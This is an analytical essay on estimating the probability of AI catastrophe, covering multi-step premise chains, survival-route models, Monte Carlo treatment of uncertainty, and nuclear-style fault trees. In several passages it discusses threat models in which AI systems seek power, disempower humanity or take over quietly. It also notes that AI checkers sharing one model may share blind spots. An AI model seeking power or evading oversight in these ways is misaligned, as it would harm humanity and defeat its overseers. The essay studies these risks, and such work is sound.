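In the AI chain, the hidden strength might be the difficulty of controlling AI, or the incompetence of the people who are supposed to control it. If the fourth premise is true, dangerous systems have passed their developers' tests, and governments have failed to stop them from doing a trillion dollars of damage. The same developers and governments must then keep the fifth premise from coming true. The superforecasters' 5% implies that these developers and governments would succeed 19 times out of 20, which is hard to believe after they have failed so badly.

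It isn't absurd, though, because a disaster also changes how people behave. Carlsmith expects serious failures to lead to recalls, new laws and perhaps international bans, and notes that nuclear accidents contributed to large cuts in the use of nuclear power. If a trillion-dollar disaster frightens governments into acting, the fourth premise makes the fifth less likely than it would be if AI's first serious attempt at power came without warning. The objection is right that forecasters have to consider how the steps are linked, but correcting for those links could raise or lower the estimate.

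The second problem, reluctance to give very high probabilities, lowers the answer every time. One commenter on the reviews imagined padding a chain with near-certainties such as "and the vacuum of space hasn't decayed". Someone who cautiously gives 99% to each of ten such items lowers the estimate by about a tenth for no reason. Leaving out a factor has the same effect as giving it 100%, and nobody thinks it arrogant to leave one out. Reluctance lowers the estimate much more when the factors are serious ones. Someone who never goes above 90% can't get more than about 53% from a six-step chain, whatever they believe about AI.

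### Whether the steps are necessary

The natural reply is that some events do need many things to happen, and a forecaster who ignores this will overestimate their probability. titotal gives the example of Herman Cain, an outsider who briefly led an earlier election race. The long campaign reduced the chances of outsiders like him, so anyone who ignored its stages would have overrated him. Carlsmith adds that stating an argument in only one or two premises can hide how much it requires, and that a bias in one method doesn't show that another method is better.

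Multiplying the premises gives the full risk only if each one is necessary for catastrophe. The sixth is necessary by definition. The second isn't, as he says himself, because someone could build an APS system out of scientific curiosity. Nor is the third, because a developer could deploy a dangerous system by accident. Systems that fall short of the APS definition might also seek power. His 5% is therefore a lower bound, even for catastrophes caused by power-seeking AI before 2070. The omitted routes raise the estimate a lot only if they are fairly likely. For example, if there is still a 5% chance of catastrophe when the first two premises are true and the third is false, that adds 0.52 × 0.60 × 0.05, or about 1.6 percentage points, which is in line with his own adjustment.

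The fourth premise is odder. Disempowering humanity would presumably cost more than a trillion dollars, so the fifth premise can't be true unless the fourth is. But participants in a workshop on the model found the trillion-dollar stage an unnatural fit for some of their scenarios. An AI might take over within days, or gain power quietly and legally because people keep handing it more responsibility. In those cases no separate disaster comes before the takeover, so a forecaster who imagines one followed by a public reaction is assuming a chance to respond that humanity may not have. Soares had a related worry, that only a narrow range of AI systems would be capable enough to do that much damage but still weak enough for people to stop.

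In an appendix, Carlsmith tested whether the length of the chain affects the answer by asking the same question with fewer steps. He gave 65% to APS systems being feasible, 35% to their being difficult to make safe, and 20% to a catastrophe after that, which again multiplies to about 5%. This is weak reassurance, as he more or less admits, because by then he was used to thinking in terms of the six premises. He also knew his earlier answer.

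Other people's reactions are more informative. Garfinkel was surprised that his numbers came to only 0.4%, and said he would have predicted closer to a couple of per cent. He thought the number of steps might have biased him downwards, even if catastrophe does require all of them. Kokotajlo's overall estimate was also higher than his product, by a factor of about 1.5, compared with about five for Garfinkel. These are only two people, and neither comparison shows that the product was wrong, since the gut estimate could have been too high. But both differences are in the direction the critics predicted, and Garfinkel did not object to low estimates in general.

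### When survival needs several things to go right

Soares's more basic objection is that the chain is backwards. He thinks catastrophe is the default once powerful AI exists, and humanity survives only if several things go right. In his view, people could fail to control AI even if it isn't especially hard to control, because they are likely to respond incompetently.

Suppose that, once powerful AI becomes possible, survival requires three things: developers must learn to make it safe, careful developers must build it before careless ones do, and somebody must then stop everyone else from building a dangerous version. If each has a 60% chance, given the ones before it, humanity survives with probability 0.6³ = 0.216, and the chance of catastrophe is about 78%. This is close to Soares's estimate, even though the probability for each step is mildly optimistic.

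Lifland, another reviewer, explained why the direction might matter in practice. Readers should ask whether the world will reach a state in which no developer releases an AI system that takes over, but the original chain tends to make them picture one system, or one group of systems, and ask whether it will take over. If ten developers each have an independent 5% chance of releasing a system that causes a catastrophe, the chance that at least one of them does is about 40%. Lifland recommended aiming for positions from which victory is likely, as good players of strategy board games do. One such position might be an agreement among the leading developers to slow down while weaker AI systems help to police the stronger ones. The reply was that a full list of what makes the future go well would include many things outside the subject, such as whether people misuse AI that works as intended.

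The reversed chain can mislead too, because it works only if every item on the list is necessary. Humanity has survived earlier dangers without a complete plan. Nobody in 1950 could have listed the conditions for avoiding nuclear war, and several plausible ones, such as trust between the superpowers, never came about. People may likewise survive AI by some route that isn't on the list. In the three-item example, careless developers might build advanced AI first and be lucky enough that it is harmless. Soares would answer that luck doesn't last when many developers are trying, but neither chain can be used to settle whether that is true of AI.

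### Four ways to survive

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, also start from survival, but their structure is closer to the original chain than to Soares's. They describe four ways in which humanity could escape, any one of which is enough:

- *Technical plateau:* scientific obstacles prevent AI from becoming extremely powerful.
- *Cultural plateau:* humanity bans the research.
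- *Alignment:* extremely powerful AI exists, but its goals prevent it from destroying humanity.
- *Oversight:* people reliably detect and disable any system that has destructive goals.

They compare these to four coins that humanity tosses in turn. Humanity is destroyed only if all four land tails. To estimate p(doom), they multiply the chance that technical plateau fails by the chance that cultural plateau fails if technical plateau has failed, and so on through the list. Some of their examples are below, each with an imaginary forecaster.

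| | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | p(doom) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| "Alignment fan" | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| "Cultural plateau fan" | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

Two of their statements about such figures are wrong. They say that someone who gives each escape a probability between 5% and 25% should put the probability of doom between roughly 24% and 81%, but the lower figure should be 32% (0.75⁴). They also write that the strong optimist thinks survival is 6,561 times more likely than the pessimist does, but it is the pessimist who thinks destruction is 6,561 times more likely than the optimist does. The optimist puts the chance of survival at 99.99%, about three times the pessimist's 34%.

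Cappelen and colleagues argue from this that p(doom) is significant, say at least 5%. Someone who gives the two plateaus together no more than an 80% chance must be at least 75% confident in alignment or oversight to keep p(doom) at or below 5%, since 0.20 × 0.25 = 0.05. The arithmetic is right, and it is fair to ask sceptics which escape they are relying on, since they often criticise stories of doom without saying. The paper gives reasons to doubt each escape. A ban, for example, would have to last even though every country had an incentive to break it.

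But the 5% comes from numbers they chose for illustration, and it depends on how they divided up the escapes. If they had counted the two plateaus as one escape, and alignment and oversight as another, a moderate optimist who still gave 50% to each would have got 25% instead of 6.25%. Their figures also can't be compared directly with the earlier ones, because they consider the next few thousand years, so a plateau has to hold far beyond 2070. They also count a drastic fall in population, or a loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices, as destruction.

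Leaving an escape off the list of escapes makes doom look too likely, while leaving a route to disaster out of the chain of premises makes it look too unlikely. Cappelen and colleagues consider some further escapes, including a lasting stalemate between hostile AI systems, and mostly treat them as special cases of the four on their list. They add that a forecaster could include a fifth entry for everything else.

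The escapes can interfere with each other, as when better oversight makes a ban less likely. In one of their scenarios, an AI system in 2030 is capable of destroying a small city, but a safety technology stops it. Because nothing terrible happens, nobody bans further research, and by 2040 a stronger system gets past the technology and destroys humanity. Suppose new safety tools raise the moderate optimist's figure for oversight from 50% to 60%. If nothing else changes, doom falls from 6.25% to 5%. But if the absence of accidents also cuts the chance of a ban from 50% to 37.5%, doom is 0.5 × 0.625 × 0.5 × 0.4, which is 6.25% again. Judging a safeguard therefore requires accounting for its effect on the other probabilities too.

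### Why the two directions give different answers

With fixed and consistent numbers, it can't matter whether a forecaster calculates the chance of disaster or the chance of survival. The six premises can be read as six chances to escape. On the original figures, humanity escapes at the first premise with probability 35%. It reaches the second with probability 65% and escapes there one time in five, which adds 13 percentage points. Continuing down the list gives

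35% + 13% + 31.2% + 7.3% + 8.1% + 0.3% = 94.9%,

which is 100% minus the 5.1% from the chain. Carlsmith included a version like this in his appendix, with every premise phrased as good news, and got about 95%. (The position is less simple when a forecaster gives a range for each input instead of a single number.)

Soares's conditions for survival, however, are a different list, not the same six premises restated in positive terms. Two lists will give consistent answers only if the forecaster works out how their items relate, which hardly anyone does. Most people estimate each item as it is presented and avoid extreme probabilities. If catastrophe needs six things to go wrong, the person who never goes above 90% can't put its probability above 53%. If survival needs six things to go right, he can't put survival above 53%, so his probability of catastrophe is at least 47%. His beliefs and caution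 are the same in both cases, so how worried he sounds depends largely on which list he is given.

A forecaster who multiplies the probabilities of six equally likely steps to catastrophe would have to assign each step about 96% to reach Soares's 77%. Carlsmith's highest probability was 95%, which he assigned to only one premise, one he said he hadn't thought about very much.

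## Treating the inputs themselves as uncertain

Forecasters are seldom sure of the numbers they put into a chain, and small changes to several of them can greatly change the result. One response is to replace each number with a distribution, which shows the values the number might take and how likely each one is. Uncertainty about what a probability should be is called second-order uncertainty. Adding it to models of AI risk has produced some strikingly low estimates, mainly because of the kind of average people used to summarise the results.

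### From a number to a distribution

Ana put the chance of extinction, given AGI, at 5%. Suppose she thinks AGI is equally likely to be fairly easy to control, with a 1% chance of extinction, or hard to control, with a 9% chance. She also considers every probability from 20% to 60% equally plausible for AGI existing by 2070. Her two distributions still average 5% and 40%.

Monte Carlo simulation turns distributions like these into a distribution of results. A computer draws a random value for each input, multiplies the values and records the result, then repeats this, usually thousands of times. One draw might be 52% and 1%, which gives 0.52%, and the next 31% and 9%, which gives 2.79%. About half of Ana's results will lie between 0.2% and 0.6% and the other half between 1.8% and 5.4%. Their average will be close to 2%, her earlier answer.

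The simulation therefore gives her no reason to bet differently on extinction today, but it shows how much new evidence could change her estimate. Her estimate would rise to 3.6% if she learned that AGI was hard to control and fall to 0.4% if she learned that it was easy. Similarly, a gambler should put the chance of heads on the first toss at 50% whether a coin is known to be fair or has an unknown bias, but ten heads in a row should change that estimate only if the bias is unknown.

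Ana made up her distributions. The published models mostly take theirs from the spread of different people's answers.

### Forty-two forecasters, shuffled

A health economist who posts as Froolow wrote *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* (2022) for an essay contest run by the Future Fund, a philanthropic fund that put the chance of catastrophe, once AGI exists, at 15%. Froolow surveyed 42 people from online communities interested in AI risk, 14 of whom considered themselves at least marginally expert. For the survey questions, Froolow adapted Carlsmith's premises to the contest by assuming that AGI exists and adding a step to exclude disasters that somebody orders an AI to cause.

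| Given AGI and the earlier steps | All 42 | The 14 experts |
|---|---|---|
| There are strong incentives to build and use it | 97.2% | 95.1% |
| Safe systems are much harder to build than unsafe ones that look attractive | 72.8% | 75.6% |
| Nobody deliberately gives the AI a catastrophic task | 62.5% | 69.3% |
| The AI meets a situation that lets it do a lot of damage | 85.1% | 85.9% |
| Its power grows until it disempowers almost all of humanity | 57.0% | 75.9% |
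| This is an existential catastrophe | 87.2% | 91.1% |
| Product of the six | 18.7% | 29.6% |
| Direct answer to the whole question | 23.2% | 39.1% |

Froolow then had a computer pick one respondent's answer to the first question at random, another's to the second, and so on, and multiply the six. It did this 5,000 times. Just over half of the products were below 3%, and about 5% were 50% or more. The essay's headline figure, a kind of average of all 5,000, was 1.6%. Froolow concluded that we more likely than not live in a world where the risk is below 3%, and that people worried about AI had been systematically overestimating it.

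The products are mostly low because high and low draws don't cancel out when multiplied. Six draws of 60% multiply to about 5%. Replacing one of them with 10% divides the result by six, but replacing one with 100%, the highest possible, multiplies it by only 1.67. A single sceptical answer is therefore enough to make a product small, and six draws have a good chance of including at least one.

This makes the result depend heavily on the most sceptical respondents. When Froolow reran the simulation without the highest and lowest 10% of answers to each question, in reply to a commenter, the headline figure rose from 1.6% to about 7%. The claim about which world we probably live in also depends on whose estimates are used. *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* repeats the simulation with the experts' answers alone, and again with adjusted figures from Carlsmith and his reviewers. In both cases, only about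 35% to 40% of the products were below 3%.

The products may not describe possible worlds. Another commenter imagined two people who both answer 50% when asked for the chance of survival. One thinks the outcome is like a coin toss. The other thinks AI is either very easy to make safe, with a 99% chance of survival, or very hard, with a 1% chance, and can't tell which. The survey records the same answer from both, so it can't be used to tell how much each person's estimate would change if they knew more. Shuffling instead measures how much people disagree with each other.

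### The Analytica model

The Modeling Transformative AI Risks project took a similar approach when it built an interactive version of Carlsmith's chain in a program called Analytica. Users can set the six probabilities with sliders or choose particular reviewers' answers, then add uncertainty based on how much the reviewers disagreed.

For each premise, the model fits a "logit-normal" distribution to the reviewers' answers. The logit of a probability p is the natural logarithm of its odds, ln(p / (1 − p)). It is 0 at 50%, about 2.2 at 90% and about −2.2 at 10%. In the model, the logits follow a bell curve centred on the logit of the chosen estimate, with its width set by the spread of the reviewers' answers. The model draws from this curve and converts each draw back into a probability, which guarantees a value between 0 and 100%.

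In one run, the simulation implied that half of experts would put the risk below 1% and only a tenth would put it above 15%. The median of the real reviewers' overall answers was higher, between 2% and 3.5%, and at least three of the twelve gave 30% or more. Twelve people are a small sample, and one of those three used his own chain, but one would expect this difference if the simulation wrongly treats each reviewer's six answers as unrelated.

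The model also lets users increase the uncertainty gradually. For Carlsmith's own numbers, the median result falls from 5% with no uncertainty to about 0.75% as the distributions widen. The mean falls only slightly, because the model keeps the median of each input fixed as it widens the distribution, and this slightly changes the input's mean. When the builders held the means fixed instead, the mean of the result stayed level.

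Finally, users can combine the chain's answer with arguments from reference classes, which are sets of past cases considered similar enough to a new case to supply its probability. One such argument is that predictions of catastrophe have usually been wrong. Another is that AI would be like a new intelligent species, and humans displaced many other species. Users rate how strongly each argument supports an AI catastrophe, from 0 to 1, and choose its weight. If the chain gives 5% and the reference classes give 1%, a simple weighted average is 3% with equal weights and 4% if the chain counts three times as much. Participants in a workshop on the model preferred equal weights. The mixing is partly meant to allow for the chance that the whole chain is wrong, but the weights are gut judgements too.

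### Why more doubt seems to make the world safer

The Analytica model's builders noticed a paradox in the falling median. Being less sure about AI shouldn't make it less dangerous, and research that removed the uncertainty surely wouldn't make it more dangerous.

A case with two inputs shows what is happening. Suppose catastrophe requires two steps, x and y, and each has a probability of either 0.1 or 0.9, with equal chances. Both averages are 0.5, so a model with single numbers would give 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. If the inputs are independent, there are four equally likely combinations:

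- 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01
- 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09
- 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09
- 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81

The median is 0.09, much lower than the original 0.25. But the mean is (0.01 + 0.09 + 0.09 + 0.81) / 4 = 0.25, exactly as before. The one very high result makes up for the three low ones. The general rule is

E[xy] = E[x]E[y] + cov(x, y),

where E means the average and cov(x, y), the covariance, measures how far the two inputs tend to be high or low together. Independent inputs have a covariance of zero, so the average of the product is the product of the averages, however wide the distributions are.

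The probability of catastrophe should be taken as the mean. If there is a 25% chance of living in each of these four worlds, the chance of catastrophe is 25% times the sum of their risks, which is the mean. The risk can therefore be "probably" 9% or less while the overall chance of catastrophe is 25%.

Froolow's data follow the rule closely. The arithmetic averages of the answers to the six questions multiply to 9.74%, and the arithmetic average of the 5,000 simulated products was 9.65%, so adding uncertainty changed the result very little. The apparent fall from 18.7% to 1.6% came from using a different average, the geometric mean of odds, which gives extreme values more influence. This average raised the result when applied to each question separately, because many people were nearly certain of some steps, and lowered it when applied to the simulated products, because many of those were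 tiny.

### What shuffling leaves out

Dependence between the inputs does change the mean of the product. If x and y in the example are always both 0.1 or both 0.9, the product is 0.01 half the time and 0.81 the other half, so its mean is 0.41. The covariance is 0.16, which accounts for the rise from 0.25. If instead one input is always 0.9 when the other is 0.1, and vice versa, the product is always 0.09.

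For AI, the inputs probably tend to rise and fall together, since someone who expects AI to be hard to make safe may also expect it to be hard to stop. One commenter on the essay imagined a forecaster who gives 10% to each of six steps, for a total of one in a million, and another who gives 99% to each, for a total of 94%. Someone who thinks the two are equally likely to be right should put the risk at 47%. Shuffling their answers lowers the mean to 0.545⁶, or 2.6%, because it creates forecasters who are pessimistic about some steps and optimistic about others, which neither original forecaster was.

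Froolow replied that most of the correlations between the survey questions were weak. Together, they still had a noticeable effect. Multiplying each respondent's own six answers and then averaging across respondents gives 17.3% instead of 9.65%. Some missing answers make the comparison inexact, but this calculation puts the survey's estimate slightly above the Future Fund's 15%.

Some of the correlation may reflect the forecasters' general optimism or pessimism, which a modeller might want to remove. But if it reflects real links between the steps, shuffling discards information that the forecasters correctly included.

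### The same doubt in the other direction

If survival, rather than catastrophe, requires several things to go right, uncertainty raises the median chance of catastrophe instead of lowering it. The same two inputs, each equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.9, could be the chances that developers learn to make AI safe and that every developer then uses the method. Humanity survives only if both happen. Multiplying the inputs now gives the chance of survival, so the chance of catastrophe is 0.99, 0.91, 0.91 or 0.19. The mean is 0.75, the same as if both inputs were fixed at 0.5, but the median rises to 0.91.

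A forecaster who reported medians could therefore claim that uncertainty makes AI safer or more dangerous, depending on which list of conditions he started from. Merely restating Carlsmith's premises as their opposites does not change the result, just as it does not with single numbers, because a range of 60% to 90% for a premise becomes 10% to 40% for its opposite.

### Why the method works for aliens

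Froolow took the shuffling method, and the title, from *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, 2018). The Fermi paradox is that the galaxy has so many stars that intelligent life ought to be common, yet nobody has seen any sign of it. People usually estimate the number of civilisations by choosing a single number for each of several factors, such as the share of planets that develop life, and multiplying them together.

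Sandberg and colleagues illustrate the problem with nine factors that could each be anything from 0 to 0.2. Using the midpoint of 0.1 for all nine gives a chance of one in a billion that intelligent life arises at any given star. In a galaxy of 100 billion stars, that means 100 civilisations on average, and the chance of finding none is about 4 in 10⁴⁴. But when a computer draws each factor at random from its range, the galaxy is empty 21% of the time.

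"Dissolving the Fermi Paradox" also randomly combined published estimates of the factors in the Drake equation. The mean number of civilisations in the galaxy was 53 million and the median was 100, but 30% of the results were below one, so an empty galaxy would not be very surprising.

As in the AI models, uncertainty doesn't change the mean, so the nine-factor galaxy has 100 civilisations on average in both versions. But people wanted to know the chance that there are none, and a few galaxies with enormous numbers of civilisations raise the average without making the other galaxies any less empty. If the expected number is N, the chance of an empty galaxy is about e^(−N), and the right calculation averages e^(−N) over all the possible values of N. Putting the average value of N into the formula gives a very different answer. In the AI chain, each simulated result is already the probability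 that people want to know, so averaging the results is enough.

*‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* quotes an illustration by the blogger Scott Alexander, in which God tosses a coin and creates either ten billion alien civilisations or none. The average is five billion, but finding no aliens would only mean that the coin had landed tails. A commenter on the essay suggested an equivalent for AI, in which the coin decides whether the risk of extinction is 3% or 33%. Before anyone sees how the coin landed, the correct estimate of the risk is the average, 18%.

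Froolow's better argument is that the spread of possible risks should affect what people do next. In a later comment, Froolow gives the example of a house that seems to have a 10% chance of catching fire each year. A builder then tells the owner that the chance is 50% for houses wired by one local electrician and 1% for all others. The owner should find out who did the wiring before buying expensive insurance, because it might be better to sell the house or do nothing. Froolow thought the equivalent question for AI was whether people could stop a system that was already trying to gain power, because the answers to it best distinguished the low-risk results from the high-risk ones. This is a good reason to study that step, although the survey doesn't show that research could settle people's disagreement about it.

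### Which average to use

Much of the argument in the comments under the essay was about how to average probabilities. The arithmetic mean is the sum of the probabilities divided by their number. The geometric mean of odds converts each of n probabilities to odds, multiplies the odds together, takes the nth root and converts the result back to a probability. For forecasts of 1% and 10%, the arithmetic mean is 5.5% and the geometric mean of odds gives 3.2%.

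The most persistent objector in the comments, an employee of the foundation behind the Future Fund writing in a personal capacity, proposed a thought experiment with two coin tosses. The first coin is fair. If it lands heads, the second coin has a 99% chance of heads, and if it lands tails, the second coin has a 1% chance. The second toss therefore has a 50% chance of heads overall. The geometric mean of 99% and 1% is only 9.9%, and it is also 9.9% for tails, so the two results don't add up to 100%.

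This example doesn't work against Froolow's method, because Froolow averaged odds rather than probabilities. The odds are 99 to 1 and 1 to 99, and their geometric mean is even odds, or 50%. The commenter then gave an example that does work against averaging odds. One coin is fair. The other has either a 2% or a 98% chance of heads, and nobody knows which. A player who needs both to land heads has either a 1% or a 49% chance of winning, so 25% overall. The geometric mean of the odds gives about 9%. If winning pays $80 and losing costs $20, a player who accepts the bet gains $5 on average, but someone who believed the 9% figure would expect to lose about $11 and refuse.

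There is a good case for the geometric mean of odds in a different situation, where several people have each considered all the evidence and a reader wants to combine their opinions. One advocate cites two large comparisons in which it beat both the arithmetic mean and the median. It also gives proper weight to the difference between 99% and 99.99%, which barely affects the arithmetic mean. And if new evidence doubles every forecaster's odds, the combined odds double too, so updating each forecast before combining them gives the same result as updating the combined forecast.

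The geometric mean of odds can give dangerous advice even when it is used to combine opinions. Suppose one surveyor puts the chance that a holiday flat will collapse tonight at 50%, and another puts it at one in ten trillion. The geometric mean of their odds is about one in three million, which seems safe enough. Most people would still sleep elsewhere, because the first surveyor might be right. *Average probabilities, not log odds* argues more generally for the arithmetic mean of probabilities.

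When exactly one of the figures is correct and nobody knows which, it is sensible to use the arithmetic mean, and some defenders of the geometric mean accept this rule. Froolow's simulated results fit this description, since they are supposed to be possible worlds and we live in only one. The right summary of them is therefore the arithmetic mean, 9.65%, not 1.6%. Froolow reported only a weak preference for the lower figure and cared more about the distribution than about any average.

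### Giving a range and nothing more

All these methods require a forecaster to say how likely each value of an input is, which the forecaster may not know. With an interval probability, the forecaster gives only a lower and an upper bound. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (Wilson, Kang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an evaluator who says that a model has a 25% to 50% chance of producing inaccurate information, rather than a 40% chance. The evaluator thinks this is at least as likely as getting two heads in two tosses of a fair coin, and at most as likely as getting heads in one toss. The interval doesn't imply that 37% is more plausible than 26%.

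Wilson and colleagues also recommend describing the knowledge behind an estimate as strong, moderate or weak. They distinguish uncertainty that more research could reduce from randomness that it could not. A range for the probability that future AI systems will seek power would mostly reflect the first kind, and the knowledge behind it would presumably count as weak.

Intervals are easy to carry through a chain. If Ana gives 30% to 50% for AGI and 1% to 10% for extinction, given AGI, the lowest possible answer is 0.30 × 0.01 = 0.3% and the highest is 0.50 × 0.10 = 5%. She doesn't have to choose a shape for the distributions or guess how the two inputs are correlated. But the ratio of the highest answer to the lowest grows with every step, and after only two steps Ana's highest is nearly 17 times her lowest.

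A wide range may be an honest estimate, but it can leave a decision-maker without an answer. Suppose an official can spend $3 million on a safeguard that would prevent a loss of $100 million, and an adviser puts the chance of the loss at 1% to 10%. The safeguard is worth buying if the chance is above 3%, but the range includes values above and below that. The official could assume the worst and use 10%, but by that rule a less informed adviser who said 1% to 30% would make more expensive safeguards look worthwhile. Waiting for a narrower range means going without the safeguard in the meantime.

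Probability intervals can lead people to turn down a guaranteed profit. *Average probabilities, not log odds* describes someone who would bet on an event at odds that imply a 1% chance, and against it at odds that imply 10%, but would take neither side at odds in between. He declines a $4 ticket that pays $100 if the event happens, because he values it at between $1 and $10. He then declines a $94 ticket that pays $100 if the event doesn't happen, because he values it at between $90 and $99. Together the tickets would have cost $98 and paid $100 whether or not the event happened. He could avoid this by considering the two offers together, but real decisions often come one at a time.

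The range doesn't matter when both ends lead to the same choice. If the safeguard cost half a million dollars instead of three million, it would be worth buying at both 1% and 10%, and the official wouldn't need a more exact number.

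## Fault trees and Bayesian networks

A chain model includes only one route to disaster, even when distributions replace its single numbers. Real accidents can usually happen in several ways, and one failure can disable several safeguards at once. Nuclear engineers have dealt with both complications since the 1970s. They use probabilistic risk assessment to calculate the chance of an accident from the chances of the component failures that could cause it, which lets them estimate the probability of accidents that have never happened.

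### A forecast of reactor accidents

In 1972 the US Atomic Energy Commission wanted Norman Rasmussen, a professor of nuclear engineering at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to estimate the probability and consequences of a major reactor accident. A modern reactor has thousands of safety components, and *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (Wellock, 2021) calls the task "mind-boggling". About 60 people worked on it over three years, at a cost of about $4 million. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which had by then taken over as regulator, published the result as the *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), also known as WASH-1400.

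American reactors of the types in the study had run for a combined total of about 200 years without melting any fuel. That record made it unlikely that the chance of a core melt was above about 1.5% per reactor per year, but it couldn't rule out any lower figure. The study's estimate was about one in 20,000, which is 300 times lower than that upper limit, so nearly all of the reassurance came from the model rather than the operating record.

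The model used fault trees, which work back from an accident to the combinations of failures that could cause it, and event trees, which work forward from a first failure through the success or failure of each later safeguard. In the NRC's comparison with everyday dangers, an American's yearly chance of dying was 1 in 4,000 on the roads, 1 in 2 million from lightning, and 1 in 5 billion from an accident at any of 100 nuclear plants. The study put the uncertainty in its nuclear accident probabilities at a factor of five in either direction.

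Two years later the NRC asked seven experts with a wide range of views on nuclear safety to examine the study. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, approved of the method but couldn't tell whether the probabilities were too high or too low. They were sure that the study had "greatly understated" its uncertainty, but couldn't say by how much. The data were thin, some of the statistics were wrong, and the study's team hadn't dealt properly with failures that share a cause.

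Some of the study's errors made reactors look too dangerous, and others made them look too safe. For example, it didn't account for people improvising during an accident. At the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama in 1975, a worker's candle set fire to the cables of several safety systems, and the operators found other ways to keep the core cool. Nobody can list every way a reactor might fail, so Lewis and colleagues thought any calculation of this kind could be doubted because of what it might leave out.

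The expert reviewers also found the study "inscrutable", because it was very hard to follow any one calculation through the report. They struggled to check a model whose assumptions were written down, although advocates of AI risk models expect such models to make reasoning visible. According to an NRC press release, the group thought that the study's review process had ignored or evaded some sound criticisms. Politicians and the public mostly read the summary, which didn't emphasise the uncertainty enough.

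An interviewer for The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors* asked Lewis whether the findings might be right but impossible to check, and he answered, "That's exactly right." The industry was less concerned. *WASH-1400* (1981), an article comparing the study's predictions with operating experience, reports that the Electric Power Research Institute thought the error bounds were perhaps too narrow, but not necessarily by a lot. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* argued that the bounds were too narrow by a factor of 13, but that the central estimate was probably 12 times too high.

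### What happened to the reactors

In March 1979, six months after the review, the core of a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. This is still the only core melt among American reactors of the types in the study, in well over 4,000 reactor-years of operation. At a rate of one in 20,000 per year, the chance of at least one core melt in that time is about one in five, so the accident doesn't discredit the study's figure. It is stronger evidence against Science Applications' estimate, because at a rate 12 times lower the chance would be only about 2%.

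The worldwide record is worse. Power reactors have run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years, so the study's rate implies about one core melt. Five reactors have melted in three accidents: one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl in 1986 and three at Fukushima in 2011. If the melts were independent, the chance of at least five would be about 0.4%. But a single tsunami caused all three at Fukushima. The chance of at least three separate accidents is about 8%, low but not extraordinary. A rate five times higher, at the top of the study's range, would fit the record well.

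This is a rough test. The study covered American designs, and Chernobyl's was quite different. Engineers also improved many reactors after 1979, partly because of what they learned from the Three Mile Island accident. Even after half a century, the record is not enough to distinguish well between a rate of one melt in 20,000 years and one in 5,000.

The study did better at identifying what was likely to go wrong. It found that small leaks, minor disturbances and human error contributed a lot to the risk, and Lewis and colleagues complained in 1978 that the NRC's priorities didn't adequately reflect this. Three Mile Island began with a minor disturbance. A valve then stuck open and let cooling water escape. The operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency supply. The reviewers were also unconvinced by the study's conclusion that earthquakes and fires added almost nothing to the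 risk, and the Fukushima accident supports their skepticism. The reviewers recommended that where data were poor, engineers use the method to find out how accidents could unfold, without pressure to quantify what they couldn't.

The NRC kept using probabilistic risk assessment. In 1989 it issued a draft update of the original study, covering five plants, and it says the method now plays a major role in its work, alongside engineering judgement.

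### A small fault tree

A fault tree connects failures through "gates". The output of an AND gate happens only if all its inputs happen. The output of an OR gate happens if at least one does. Here is a much simplified tree for a core melt:

- The core melts if normal cooling fails AND emergency cooling fails.
- Emergency cooling fails if its pump breaks OR it has no electricity.
- It has no electricity if the grid is down AND the diesel generator doesn't start.

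Suppose normal cooling fails in 1% of years. When the plant needs emergency cooling, the pump has a 2% chance of breaking, the grid a 5% chance of being down and the generator a 10% chance of not starting. If all these failures are independent, an AND gate multiplies its inputs, so the chance of having no electricity is 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.5%. For an OR gate it is easiest to calculate the chance that nothing fails and subtract it from 1:

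1 − (0.98 × 0.995) = 2.5%.

Emergency cooling therefore fails 2.5% of the time, and the core melts with a probability of 0.01 × 0.025, or about 1 in 4,000 per year.

The tree also makes it easy to compare repairs. A pump that fails half as often would cut the failure rate of emergency cooling from 2.5% to 1.5%. A generator that fails half as often would cut it only to 2.2%, even though the generator is less reliable than the pump, because the generator matters only when the grid is down too.

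An event tree would start with the failure of normal cooling and branch on what happens next. If emergency cooling works, the core survives. If not, the core melts, and the tree branches again on whether the building around the reactor holds in the radioactivity. If the building has a 10% chance of failing, a large release has a probability of 1 in 40,000 per year. Engineers often use a fault tree to calculate the probability at each branch of an event tree. Carlsmith's six premises are a single path through an event tree, the one on which every safeguard fails.

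### Safeguards that fail together

The calculation assumed that normal cooling and the grid fail independently. But normal cooling may run on electricity from the same grid, so one outage could stop it and also cut off grid power to emergency cooling. Suppose grid outages cause half of all normal cooling failures. The chance that emergency cooling has no electricity then rises from 0.5% to 0.50 × 0.10, or 5%, and the chance of a core melt nearly triples, to about 1 in 1,450, even though no component has become less reliable.

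Shared causes matter most when designers rely on several safeguards. Two independent safeguards that each fail 10% of the time will both fail 0.10 × 0.10 = 1% of the time. If a shared cause, such as a fire or a design error, accounts for half of each one's failures, it disables both 5% of the time. Including the times they both fail by coincidence, the total is about 5.3%.

Adding a third safeguard of the same kind hardly helps. If the three failed independently, all of them would fail only 0.1% of the time, but the common cause keeps the figure at about 5%. A safeguard that the fire can't reach would help more.

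If a company uses three AI systems to check a fourth, and all of them come from the same underlying model, they may have the same blind spots, so a message that fools one checker may fool all three. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) finds that published work on quantifying AI risk tends to overlook such dependencies. Overlooking them usually makes a set of safeguards look more reliable than it is.

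### A fault tree for superintelligence

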